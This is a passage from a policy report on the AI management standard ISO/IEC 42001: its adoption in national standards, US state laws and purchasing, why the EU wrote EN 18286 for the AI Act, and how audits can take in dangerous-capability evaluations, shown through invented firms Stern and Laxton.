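The committee could instead publish new documents alongside the standard. A technical specification is often quicker to produce than a full international standard because it needs less agreement. The business plan's new projects include reporting AI incidents, addressing risks in generative AI and a series on testing AI systems. European standards bodies went further for the EU's AI Act and wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. But a certified organisation can ignore a companion document unless a law, a contract or a new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 makes it compulsory.

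Companion documents can also be slow. A guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001 entered the work programme in March 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 42003*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). ISO still listed the guide at the same stage in June 2026.

There is no sign that a revision of ISO/IEC 42001 itself has begun. In September 2025, Genorma's catalogue entry for the standard showed only the 2023 edition. The European edition of March 2026 still has the 2023 text (Standards.ie, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026).

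The business plan suggests little urgency. The working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 lists an "assessment of possible revision" of its existing work at 36 months, or about September 2028, and again at five years or more. Another group, which works on computational methods, lists a "potential AGI related topic" at five years or more. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

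### Ten doublings in one revision

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would double 10 times during a 36-month revision, growing by a factor of 1,024. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models was 27 hours. Ten doublings would take it to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. This isn't a forecast, because the trend could slow or speed up, and progress on software tasks is only indirect evidence about biological or chemical weapons. Still, at the current rate the horizon would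 grow about tenfold between yearly surveillance audits.

Some of the standard should hold up well at this pace. It requires an organisation to reassess its risks after a significant change, which is as sensible for a frontier model as for a spam filter. A developer that follows this rule would assess each major new model without waiting for an auditor or a new edition.

The list of controls and the examples will probably become outdated sooner, and Dhiman already sees a widening gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and both general-purpose AI and agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Adding specific tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities could help close this gap, but for frontier models these would need updating much more often than the standard is revised. ISO/IEC 42001 can go eight years between editions partly because it leaves such details to the organisation.

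## How ISO/IEC 42001 entered national standards, laws and purchasing rules

Since December 2023, standards bodies in many countries have republished ISO/IEC 42001, but lawmakers and buyers have been slower to require it.

### National editions

Republishing an international standard takes a national body little work. An edition that leaves the requirements unchanged is called an identical adoption, and India published one in 2024. The American edition, from the information technology standards committee INCITS, and the Australian one, AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, are also identical and keep the ISO number. China and Japan translated the same requirements but gave their editions new numbers, GB/T 45081-2024 and JIS Q 42001:2025. The Chinese standard is recommended, not compulsory, as the T in its number indicates. A company that meets any of these editions also meets the international text, so it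 doesn't need a separate audit for each country.

When CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, adopts a European standard, its rules require all 34 member national standards bodies to publish the text unchanged as a national standard and to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. This applies even to members that voted against the standard, and to Britain's BSI, which stayed in CEN after Britain left the European Union.

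The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is dated 18 March 2026. Standards.ie lists the Dutch, Swedish and Spanish versions as identical to it, and the British and Irish ones as "equivalent". The difference in labels probably means little, since CEN's rules don't let members change the text.

The duty to withdraw conflicting standards could matter for frontier AI. The Dutch standards body, for example, could not keep an AI management standard that contradicted the European text. It could probably still publish a standard on a subject ISO/IEC 42001 omits, such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. But CEN's rules bind only standards bodies, so a Dutch company can ignore ISO/IEC 42001. The EU also declined to rely on it for the AI Act.

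Identical national adoptions make a standard only slightly harder to change, because each national body can simply republish the text when ISO revises it. The main drawback is delay. Europe's edition came out 27 months after ISO's. If ISO published a second edition in December 2031 and Europe took equally long, the European edition would come out in March 2034.

### What trade law asks of governments

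Trade law gives governments a reason to base their rules on an international standard. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, aims to stop countries from using product rules to keep out imports. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a compulsory product rule (a "technical regulation") must use the relevant international standard "as a basis" for it, if one exists or is nearly complete.

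The article makes an exception where the standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. The agreement's list of legitimate objectives includes national security and the protection of human health or safety. If a government bases a rule on the standard to pursue one of the listed objectives, the WTO presumes that the rule doesn't restrict trade unnecessarily, although another country can try to prove otherwise.

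A WTO dispute over tinned fish shows how this works. The European Union allowed only one species to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard allowed the name for other species too, if the label added something like the country of origin. Peru, which exported one of those other species, complained and won in 2002. The WTO's Appellate Body decided that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate, and found that Peru had done so.

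Article 2.4 might not apply to a law requiring companies to follow ISO/IEC 42001. The agreement covers goods and the methods used to produce them, but most businesses use frontier models through an online service. A rule about how a company organises its AI work may also be too far removed from any product to count as a technical regulation.

Even if Article 2.4 did apply, it would probably not prevent a government from requiring dangerous-capability evaluations. The government could point out that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require them and is therefore a poor way to keep a model from helping someone build a weapon. A country that objected would have to show that the standard was good enough for that purpose. The article is therefore more likely to encourage governments to use ISO/IEC 42001 when they regulate ordinary AI products than to restrict how they regulate frontier models.

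### Colorado names the standard, then drops it

A 2024 Colorado act refers to ISO/IEC 42001 in its rules on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's overview for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the act as the first US law to require companies that use AI to follow this kind of framework.

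ISO/IEC 42001 appears twice in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024), a late version of the bill. The first mention is in a clause that required deployers, the companies that use a high-risk system, to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the standard, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* quotes the same clause from the enacted law.

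The second mention was in a defence that companies could use if the state's attorney general sued them. Suppose the 60-person firm that sells software for sorting job applications found that its product was marking down older applicants. To use the defence, the firm would have had to find the fault through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and fix it. It would also have had to prove that it otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an accepted alternative. A certificate would have helped with part of this but would not have been enough alone.

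No company ever used the defence. Lawmakers postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, as Byte Back (2026) reported. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mentions neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework. It drops the risk management programme and the defence, but the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

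According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the legislature adopted a proposal from the governor's working group almost word for word. Byte Back attributes the change to complaints that the old act was too broad, too burdensome and too uncertain. ISO/IEC 42001 seems to have dropped out of the law only because the duties it supported did. This suggests that naming a standard in a law doesn't entrench it for long if the law is unpopular. But the old act was also easy to repeal because it had never applied to anyone. Repeal would probably have been harder after companies had spent a few years buying audits to protect themselves from lawsuits.

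### Kentucky, Montana and Texas

Kentucky went further than Colorado, but only for its own government. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, in force since 24 March 2025, requires a state committee to write AI policy standards that "adhere to the latest version" of ISO/IEC 42001. That clause offers no alternative, but a later one on risk management for high-risk systems accepts either ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework.

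The Kentucky law doesn't require agencies or their suppliers to get certified, and it doesn't define what it means for a policy to "adhere" to the standard. The committee could write policies that closely follow the standard's headings without any agency having a working management system or carrying out the internal audits and management reviews that the standard requires.

Montana's law covers critical infrastructure that AI controls in whole or in part. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator must write a risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy has to consider the NIST framework, another recognised framework, or "the ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard". The standard's number is missing its final digit, both in the code and in the text that the Montana Legislature passed.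 The intended standard is obvious, and an operator can choose a different framework, so the mistake probably has no practical effect.

An earlier version of Montana's bill would also have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that lawmakers removed this requirement and kept only the one for a policy. An inspector could have tested the shutdown by asking the operator to switch the AI off. A policy that "considers" a standard is much easier to produce, and an inspector would learn much less from it about whether the plant is safe.

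Texas's AI law gives companies a defence if they follow the NIST framework or another nationally or internationally recognised one, according to Fryc. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to the standard would have to argue that it qualifies, though it would have a good argument. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) dates the law to June 2025, with effect from January 2026. The law, Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, could matter to many companies because it covers anyone who does business in the state, develops or deploys AI there, or makes a product that its residents use.

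| Law or bill | Who has to act | Role of ISO/IEC 42001 | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (replaced before it took effect) | Companies that develop or use high-risk AI | A benchmark for risk programmes and part of a legal defence | NIST or another framework for risk programmes; another framework for the defence |
| Kentucky, 2025 | State government | State policy standards must adhere to it | None for general policy; another framework for high-risk systems |
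| Montana, 2025 | Operators of AI-controlled infrastructure | One of the documents a risk policy can consider | NIST or another framework |
| Texas, 2025 | Companies that develop or use AI | Not named, but may count as a recognised framework | NIST or another framework |
| Washington State, HB 2157 (proposed) | Companies that develop or use AI | Following it would create a presumption of compliance | NIST; deployers could also use a similarly rigorous standard |

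None of these laws is mainly about frontier models. Fryc found that state bills on frontier models refer to "industry-consensus best practices" and to national or international standards without naming particular ones. California's SB 53 does the same. Lawmakers have mostly used ISO/IEC 42001 for ordinary uses of AI and have left themselves more freedom with frontier models, where the dangers are greatest and the tests are changing fastest.

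### Why "the latest version" matters

If a state required companies to follow "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" and ISO published a second edition in 2031, certification bodies would move their clients to the new edition over the next few years while the law still required the old one. A company might have to keep two sets of procedures until lawmakers updated the reference, which might take years. The law would also give companies a reason to oppose revising the standard.

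Kentucky's wording avoids this problem because a new edition replaces the old one in the law without a legislative vote. The Texas Legislature used similar wording in a cybersecurity law, accepting "a current version" of several frameworks, including the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security. Colorado's 2024 act specified the "latest version" of the NIST framework but mentioned ISO/IEC 42001 without a date. A court could have read that as either the edition that existed when the act passed or whichever edition was current.

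The drawback is that lawmakers accept a text they haven't seen. ISO's members, most of them from other countries, could weaken the law by weakening a requirement in the standard. Some American courts have objected to this kind of open-ended reference because it gives lawmaking power to a private body.

A reference to the latest version still ties the law to one standard. If ISO published requirements for dangerous-capability evaluations in a separate document, Kentucky's policies would not have to follow it. Montana avoids this problem too by accepting "another recognised framework", but this lets a company choose the least demanding one that qualifies.

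### Standards as evidence in court

A standard can affect a lawsuit even if no law mentions it. In a negligence case, a court must decide whether a company took reasonable care, and Fryc explains that American courts often treat industry standards as evidence of what that involves. Most of these courts also consider standards when deciding whether a product was defective. Fryc concludes that frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming "de facto legal requirements".

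That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The negligence rulings that Fryc quotes date from 2000 and 2012, long before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, and in one of them the court said that advisory guidelines are admissible but not conclusive. They show that a company could offer its certificate as evidence, but not that a company without one would lose.

Fryc also describes cases in which following industry standards did not protect manufacturers from punitive damages, which courts impose to punish especially bad conduct. In one, the manufacturer had resisted safer designs to save money. In another, it knew of a remaining danger and neither warned people nor fixed it. A frontier developer could easily end up in the second manufacturer's position. If its own tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it then released the model without adequate safeguards, its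 ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would probably not help it much. The test records it kept for auditors might even become evidence against it.

### Do buyers ask for it?

Purchasing could entrench the standard faster than legislation, because a large customer can change its contract terms without outside approval. But many of the claims that this is already happening come from companies that could profit from it. Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, asserts in *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* that ISO/IEC 42001 has become "a vendor requirement in enterprise buying reviews". AI CERTs, which sells AI training and credentials, reports that cloud customers now ask for proof of compliance and that certification bodies have more audits than they can easily handle.

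AI CERTs also reports, citing Deloitte analysts, that suppliers' main motive for getting certified is to stand out from their competitors. That motive makes more sense in a market where some buyers ask about the standard but few require it. If buyers generally insisted on a certificate, having one wouldn't set a supplier apart from other bidders.

*ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, by the accounting and advisory group BDO, acknowledges that certification is less common among organisations that use AI only internally. This point is more persuasive because it runs against BDO's commercial interest. It is also what one would expect if companies get certified mainly to reassure customers, since a bank that uses AI only to sort its own paperwork has nobody to show the certificate to.

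Buyers do ask for other standards. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes a survey with 861 responses. The main reasons for using standards day to day were quality and safety, and others included supplier requirements and regulatory compliance. The survey covered standards of every kind, and most responses came from small and medium-sized firms and from Europe, so it shows that purchasing can spread a standard but not whether it has spread ISO/IEC 42001.

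Suppliers' own announcements are firmer evidence, at least of which certifications they have obtained. In November 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced an accredited certificate covering Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. It passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. If a contract required only that the supplier be "certified to ISO/IEC 42001", AWS could have met that requirement while selling a service the auditors had never examined, so a careful buyer would specify which service the certificate must cover.

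### How many certificates there are

ISO publishes an annual survey of certificates. According to IAF's *2020 ISO survey results published* (2021), it counts those issued by certification bodies with recognised accreditation, so it leaves out certificates from unaccredited firms. IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, is the association of accreditation bodies. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary by a certification company, gives these totals:

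| Standard | Subject | Certificates in 2024 | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,474,118 | 2,321,640 |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 676,232 | 1,176,389 |
| ISO 45001 | Health and safety at work | 542,527 | 941,546 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 96,709 | 179,877 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Artificial intelligence | Not listed | Not listed |

The summary lists 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. The survey had probably not yet begun to count certificates for the standard, which was one year old. The omission doesn't necessarily mean that very few certificates existed, because the list includes an oil and gas industry standard with only 26. Press releases from well-known companies are a poor substitute for a worldwide figure, and without one nobody can say with much confidence how fast certification is growing.

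The totals for the older standards also need care. Global STD gives 837,978 ISO 9001 certificates for 2023, which would mean the number rose by 76 per cent in a single year. That is hard to believe of a standard from the 1980s, and a change in which countries or certification bodies reported is a more likely explanation. According to Global STD, China accounts for 355,480 of the ISO 45001 certificates, or about two-thirds, so a year without Chinese data would cut the reported total by that much.

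A new management-system standard can spread quickly when it replaces an older one. ISO published ISO 45001 in 2018 to replace OHSAS 18001, and IAF reports that the number of ISO 45001 certificates rose by 392 per cent in 2020. Many companies were switching from the older standard. ISO/IEC 42001 had no such predecessor, so most companies that adopt it will have no earlier certificate to switch from. ISO/IEC 27001 is probably a better guide to how fast it will spread, since the two standards appeal to similar companies for similar reasons. Nearly two decades after its publication in 2005, ISO/IEC 27001 had about one certificate for every 15 under ISO 9001.

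### How embedded the standard is now

ISO/IEC 42001 has no obvious rival as the international standard for managing AI, and the national editions make one unlikely to appear soon. But it is still optional for most private companies. Of the four state laws, only Kentucky's has a clause that requires the standard and accepts no substitute, and that clause binds a state committee. The others let companies use the NIST framework or something similar. This is weak evidence of lock-in, because most lawmakers would have little to rewrite if a better standard appeared, and most companies have no certificate to give up.

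Individual suppliers may already be more committed. A cloud company that has trained staff, rewritten its procedures and advertised its certificate would be reluctant to start again, particularly if its largest customers had put the standard in their contracts. But first certificates are weak evidence of commitment, because a company may buy one out of curiosity or for publicity. Renewals should be better evidence, because companies will know by then whether the certificate has won them any business. Certificates issued in late 2024 will expire in late 2027, about a year before ISO's members must decide whether to revise the standard.

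## Why the European Union wrote a separate standard for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 had been out for seven months when the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and relying on it would have saved a lot of work. Instead, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had Europe's standards bodies write a new standard, EN 18286.

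An AI system counts as high-risk if its use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists hiring as one of these uses, so the 60-person firm that sells software for sorting job applications would have to comply.

### How a European standard gets legal force

EU product laws usually set out what a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These bodies can write a new standard or adopt or adapt an international one, so the procedure didn't rule out ISO/IEC 42001. In *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), published the month after ISO/IEC 42001, the law firm DLA Piper expected Europe to adopt the standard and give it harmonised status.

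A harmonised standard gains legal force only after the European Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Anyone who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must show that a company does not comply. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements.

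Following a harmonised standard is still voluntary. The sorting firm could design its own quality system from the Act, but it would then have to persuade an inspector that the system was good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help as evidence, but it carries no presumption of conformity, even now that ISO/IEC 42001 has a European edition.

### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system. Smith goes through the article's requirements one by one in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Many of them would be familiar to anyone who knows ISO/IEC 42001, including assigning responsibilities, keeping records, managing data, and testing systems before, during and after development.

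Other items come from product safety law. The firm needs a strategy for complying with the Act, including a procedure for handling changes to its software. It must also run the risk management system that Article 9 requires, monitor the software after selling it and report serious incidents to the authorities.

"Quality" here therefore means compliance with the Act, as Smith explains. This surprises many people who know quality management from other industries. Software that customers love would still fail on quality if it broke the Act's rules on human oversight.

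The Act is less demanding about who checks the quality system, and lets providers of most high-risk systems do it themselves. According to Smith, however, providers of biometric identification must have their quality systems examined by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The sorting firm could therefore apply EN 18286 without an outside audit, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate always involves one.

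### What ISO/IEC 42001 lacked

The main criticisms came from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, May 2023) found that the international standards then under consideration partly covered the planned Act. It noted that Europe already planned its own standards for many of the remaining gaps.

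After the Act became law, Soler Garrido and other colleagues argued in the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects individuals. *AI Cards* (2024) raises a similar problem with ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty without relating it to harm to individuals. If the sorting software wrongly rejected a few older applicants, the firm's sales might barely change, but those applicants could miss out on a job.

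This criticism is a little too strong. ISO/IEC 42001 does cover consequences for individuals and societies, though each organisation using it sets its own criteria for assessing them.

The Joint Research Centre also objected that international standards address the organisation, whereas the Act regulates each AI system. A well-run company can still sell a bad product. The centre wanted the new standards to cover a product from the first idea to monitoring after its release.

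The freedom that ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations was another obstacle. The Joint Research Centre asked in general terms for clear and explicit criteria. Smith writes more directly that a harmonised standard may not leave providers to make arbitrary decisions, such as selecting from the list of controls in ISO/IEC 42001. This is probably the strongest objection, because a company that could choose its own limits and then claim a presumption of conformity for staying within them would in effect be deciding what the law required of it.

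ISO/IEC 42001 could still be useful for the Act. The Joint Research Centre called it "not aligned in objectives and approach" but thought the new standard could refer to some of its clauses. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) was more positive and found that ISO/IEC 42001 contains essential elements for meeting the Act's articles on risk and quality management.

### From the request to the Official Journal

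The Commission asked for the standards before the Act was final. CEN and CENELEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, gave the work to JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. The dates below come from Smith; the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), which contains a JTC 21 presentation; CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026); and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

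| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| May 2024 | The Commission's AI Office indicates that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fully match the Act |
| October 2024 | Approval of the project that becomes EN 18286 |
| First half of 2025 | A revised request moves the deadline to August 2026 |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry on the draft |
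| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal publishes Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites the standard |

The whole process took 41 months, but the project took only 21 months from approval to adoption, about half as long as ISO/IEC 42001. The other long delay came at the beginning, when 17 months passed before the project existed. The Joint Research Centre reported that the committees struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what they should cover. JTC 21 also had to decide how closely to work with ISO and the IEC. By September 2024 it had declined to write the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with them, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

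The project therefore began only six months before the original deadline, and the public enquiry alone takes 12 weeks. JTC 21 told the Council in September 2025 that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard.

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft then went well, the draft could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. JTC 21 also set strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

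Skipping the formal vote saves months, but it means publishing a standard before anyone has answered its critics. EN 18286 seems to have followed the normal process, since CEN's entry records a formal vote. The other standards may be more likely to have this problem. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more openness about how the AI standards are developed.

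The citation also didn't settle whether EN 18286 confers a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A recital in the European Commission's revised request links the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, which cover AI systems, and doesn't mention Article 17. Smith wrote during the enquiry that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. The Commission's decision to cite the standard suggests it believes the presumption applies.

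### The law waited for the standards

The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026. Duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery, were due to start a year later. Without harmonised standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the Act required.

Lawmakers postponed both dates in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for high-risk uses now start in December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products in August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first duties would have applied. It says compliance had become more burdensome than expected partly because of the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

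The Act already allowed the Commission to issue common specifications, its own technical rules, if the standards bodies missed their deadlines, but lawmakers gave them more time instead. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer rules on when it can use common specifications. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took less time than the current six-year average.

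### What EN 18286 changes

The two standards differ most in their starting points and in how much a company may leave out. The EN 18286 clause numbers below come from the enquiry draft, and some changed in the final text.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The organisation's circumstances and interested parties (4.1, 4.2) | The legal requirements that apply and a strategy for meeting them (4.2, 4.4) |
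| Risk | Risks to the organisation and to people, judged by the organisation's own criteria (6.1) | Risks from the product (8.1), separate from risks to the running of the quality system (6.1) |
| Design, testing and data | Controls in Annex A, which an organisation can leave out if it justifies doing so | Clauses in the main text (8.3 to 8.5) |
| Changes to a system | Planned changes to the management system (6.3) and new risk assessments after significant changes (8.2) | A separate clause on changes to AI systems (9.3) |
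| After release | Controls in Annex A, such as a way for outsiders to report harm | Clauses on monitoring products and reporting serious incidents (9.4, 9.5) |
| People affected | An impact assessment (6.1.4) | Guidance on consulting them about fundamental rights (Annex A) |

Suppose the sorting firm learned six months after a release that its software was rejecting qualified applicants with disabilities. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it would have to reassess the risk if this counted as a significant change, but it could judge the result by its own criteria. Under EN 18286, it would also have to consider whether this was a serious incident that it had to report to the authorities.

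The firm would also have less say over what the system covers. It could probably still leave out its customer-service chatbot if the chatbot isn't high-risk, but not the sorting software, because Article 17 applies to that software however the firm defines the system's scope.

EN 18286 leaves the detailed rules for managing risks to another standard, prEN 18228, which covers Article 9. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) reports that prEN 18228 requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is when they identify its risks. The draft had not reached public enquiry in early 2026. Until CEN and CENELEC finish it and the Commission cites it, the firm can presume that its quality system is adequate, but not that the risk assessments within it are.

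Even then, the firm may have to choose some of its own numbers. The Joint Research Centre accepts that a standard covering every kind of AI system might not be able to prescribe accuracy measures and limits. It wants companies to show that the ones they choose are appropriate for the Act's aims. If the firm kept its limit of 2 percentage points on the gap between men's and women's rejection rates, it would have to explain why that limit protected applicants well enough, and its own willingness to accept the gap would not be a sufficient reason.

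### What EN 18286 keeps

Many definitions in the draft EN 18286 come from the common text that ISO uses for all its management-system standards. One is the definition of effectiveness, which depends on the results an organisation planned. EN 18286 requires those results to include compliance with the Act, so the same definition becomes more demanding.

Two annexes to the draft match its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an article by the law firm CMS, concludes that most organisations can "adapt rather than rebuild" their existing systems. The sorting firm could keep much of its training, document control and management reviews, and spend most of its effort on legal requirements, product risks and monitoring after release. This overlap keeps the cost of a second system low in the earlier switching example.

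However, EN 18286 doesn't depend on ISO/IEC 42001. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the draft deliberately avoids normative references, which would make other standards part of its own requirements. If ISO revised ISO/IEC 42001 in 2031, EN 18286 would stay the same. ISO's members therefore can't change what EU law accepts, although they can change what Kentucky accepts because it refers to the latest version. If EN 18286 itself changed, the Commission would have to take the extra step of reviewing the new edition and citing it in the Official Journal, which cites the 2026 edition.

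### How much the early standard mattered

ISO/IEC 42001 had every advantage of an early standard except a large number of users. It was international and available, and at least one large law firm expected the EU to adopt it. Yet within about five months of the standard's publication, the AI Office indicated that it did not fully match the Act. A regulator can pass over an early standard more easily than a company can. In the switching example, a company that moves alone loses the benefit of using the same standard as everyone else. The Commission could attach a new benefit, the presumption of conformity, to whichever standard it chose.

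The timing probably made it easier for the Commission to reject the standard, because few companies had certificates to defend in May 2024. The case is therefore weaker evidence about what a regulator could do in 2034, after a decade of audits and contracts based on it.

Replacing ISO/IEC 42001 for this one purpose still took until October 2026, almost three years after that standard was published, and lawmakers had to postpone the Act's main duties in the meantime. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't seem to have caused much of that delay. The Act wasn't final until mid-2024, the committees argued about what to write, and many of the experts were new. Even if the Commission had accepted ISO/IEC 42001, it would still have needed standards for risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity.

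The new standard, EN 18286, is also a management-system standard, but that approach is much older than ISO/IEC 42001. Article 17 requires a quality management system, and the Joint Research Centre recommended learning from the quality standards that already support EU product safety laws, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices. EN 18286 is therefore better evidence that the management-system approach has become entrenched than that ISO/IEC 42001 has.

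### High-risk systems and frontier models

EN 18286 addresses high-risk AI systems, not the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mostly by its intended use, so even a simple program that ranks job applicants qualifies. Being able to help someone make a biological weapon doesn't by itself make a frontier model high-risk.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. As Nannini and colleagues explain, the strictest apply to models that were trained with more than 10^25 computing operations or that the Commission designates. The Commission's request for standards left out the duties for general-purpose models. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to help meet those duties, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

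If the sorting firm built its software on Claude, the firm would be responsible for the sorting system and Anthropic for the model. EN 18286 would require the firm to manage its suppliers, and the Joint Research Centre wants the harmonised standards to work for systems that contain general-purpose models. The firm would need to know whether Claude treated job applicants fairly, but EN 18286 would not require either company to find out whether Claude could help make a weapon.

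## Whether an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can take in a dangerous-capability evaluation

A developer can make a dangerous-capability evaluation part of its AI management system, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can then examine it like any other procedure. The auditor's grounds for objecting depend mostly on what the developer has written down. Two invented companies, Stern and Laxton, illustrate this.

### Two tests for the same danger

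Stern and Laxton are each about to release a frontier model. Each wants to know whether its own model could help a person with a biology degree fix a failing experiment on the way to making a biological weapon. In each test task, the model reads about a laboratory procedure that went wrong and has to work out why. The procedure uses a harmless organism in place of the dangerous one. The model succeeds if its advice would have fixed the procedure.

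| | Stern | Laxton |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Add safeguards unless the success rate is below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence | Add safeguards if the model succeeds more than half the time |
| Tasks | 100 | 10 |
| Version tested | One without training to refuse, with search tools and software | The one customers will use, which refuses most dangerous requests |
| Testers | An outside laboratory, over four weeks | Two of its own engineers, in an afternoon |
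| Successes | 0 | 0 |

Both companies release their models without extra safeguards. (Many real frontier models would do better on tasks like these, but zero keeps the arithmetic simple.)

### What a score of zero rules out

If Stern's model would succeed on 3 per cent of such tasks, it would fail 100 independent tasks in a row with probability 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent. A score of zero out of 100 is therefore barely compatible with a 3 per cent success rate. After n independent tries without a success, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n for large n.

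| Independent tries without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Both companies have met their own thresholds, even with the statistics done properly. Stern's upper bound is 3 per cent, below its limit of 5 per cent. One success would have raised the bound to 4.7 per cent, still within the limit, but two would have raised it to 6.2 per cent, above the limit. Laxton's upper bound is 26 per cent, below its limit of 50 per cent.

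A success rate of 3 per cent may not be low enough. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one working answer, though they would still have to recognise it.

The tries also have to be independent. If Stern had run 10 tasks 10 times each, and the model got the same result every time it tried a given task, Stern would have learned no more from the 100 tries than from 10. The upper bound would be 26 per cent, the same as Laxton's.

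Laxton's model refused most of the questions, so the test mainly measured the refusals, which is a worse problem than the small sample. Laxton could run 1,000 tasks on the same version, get an upper bound of 0.3 per cent, and still know almost nothing about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

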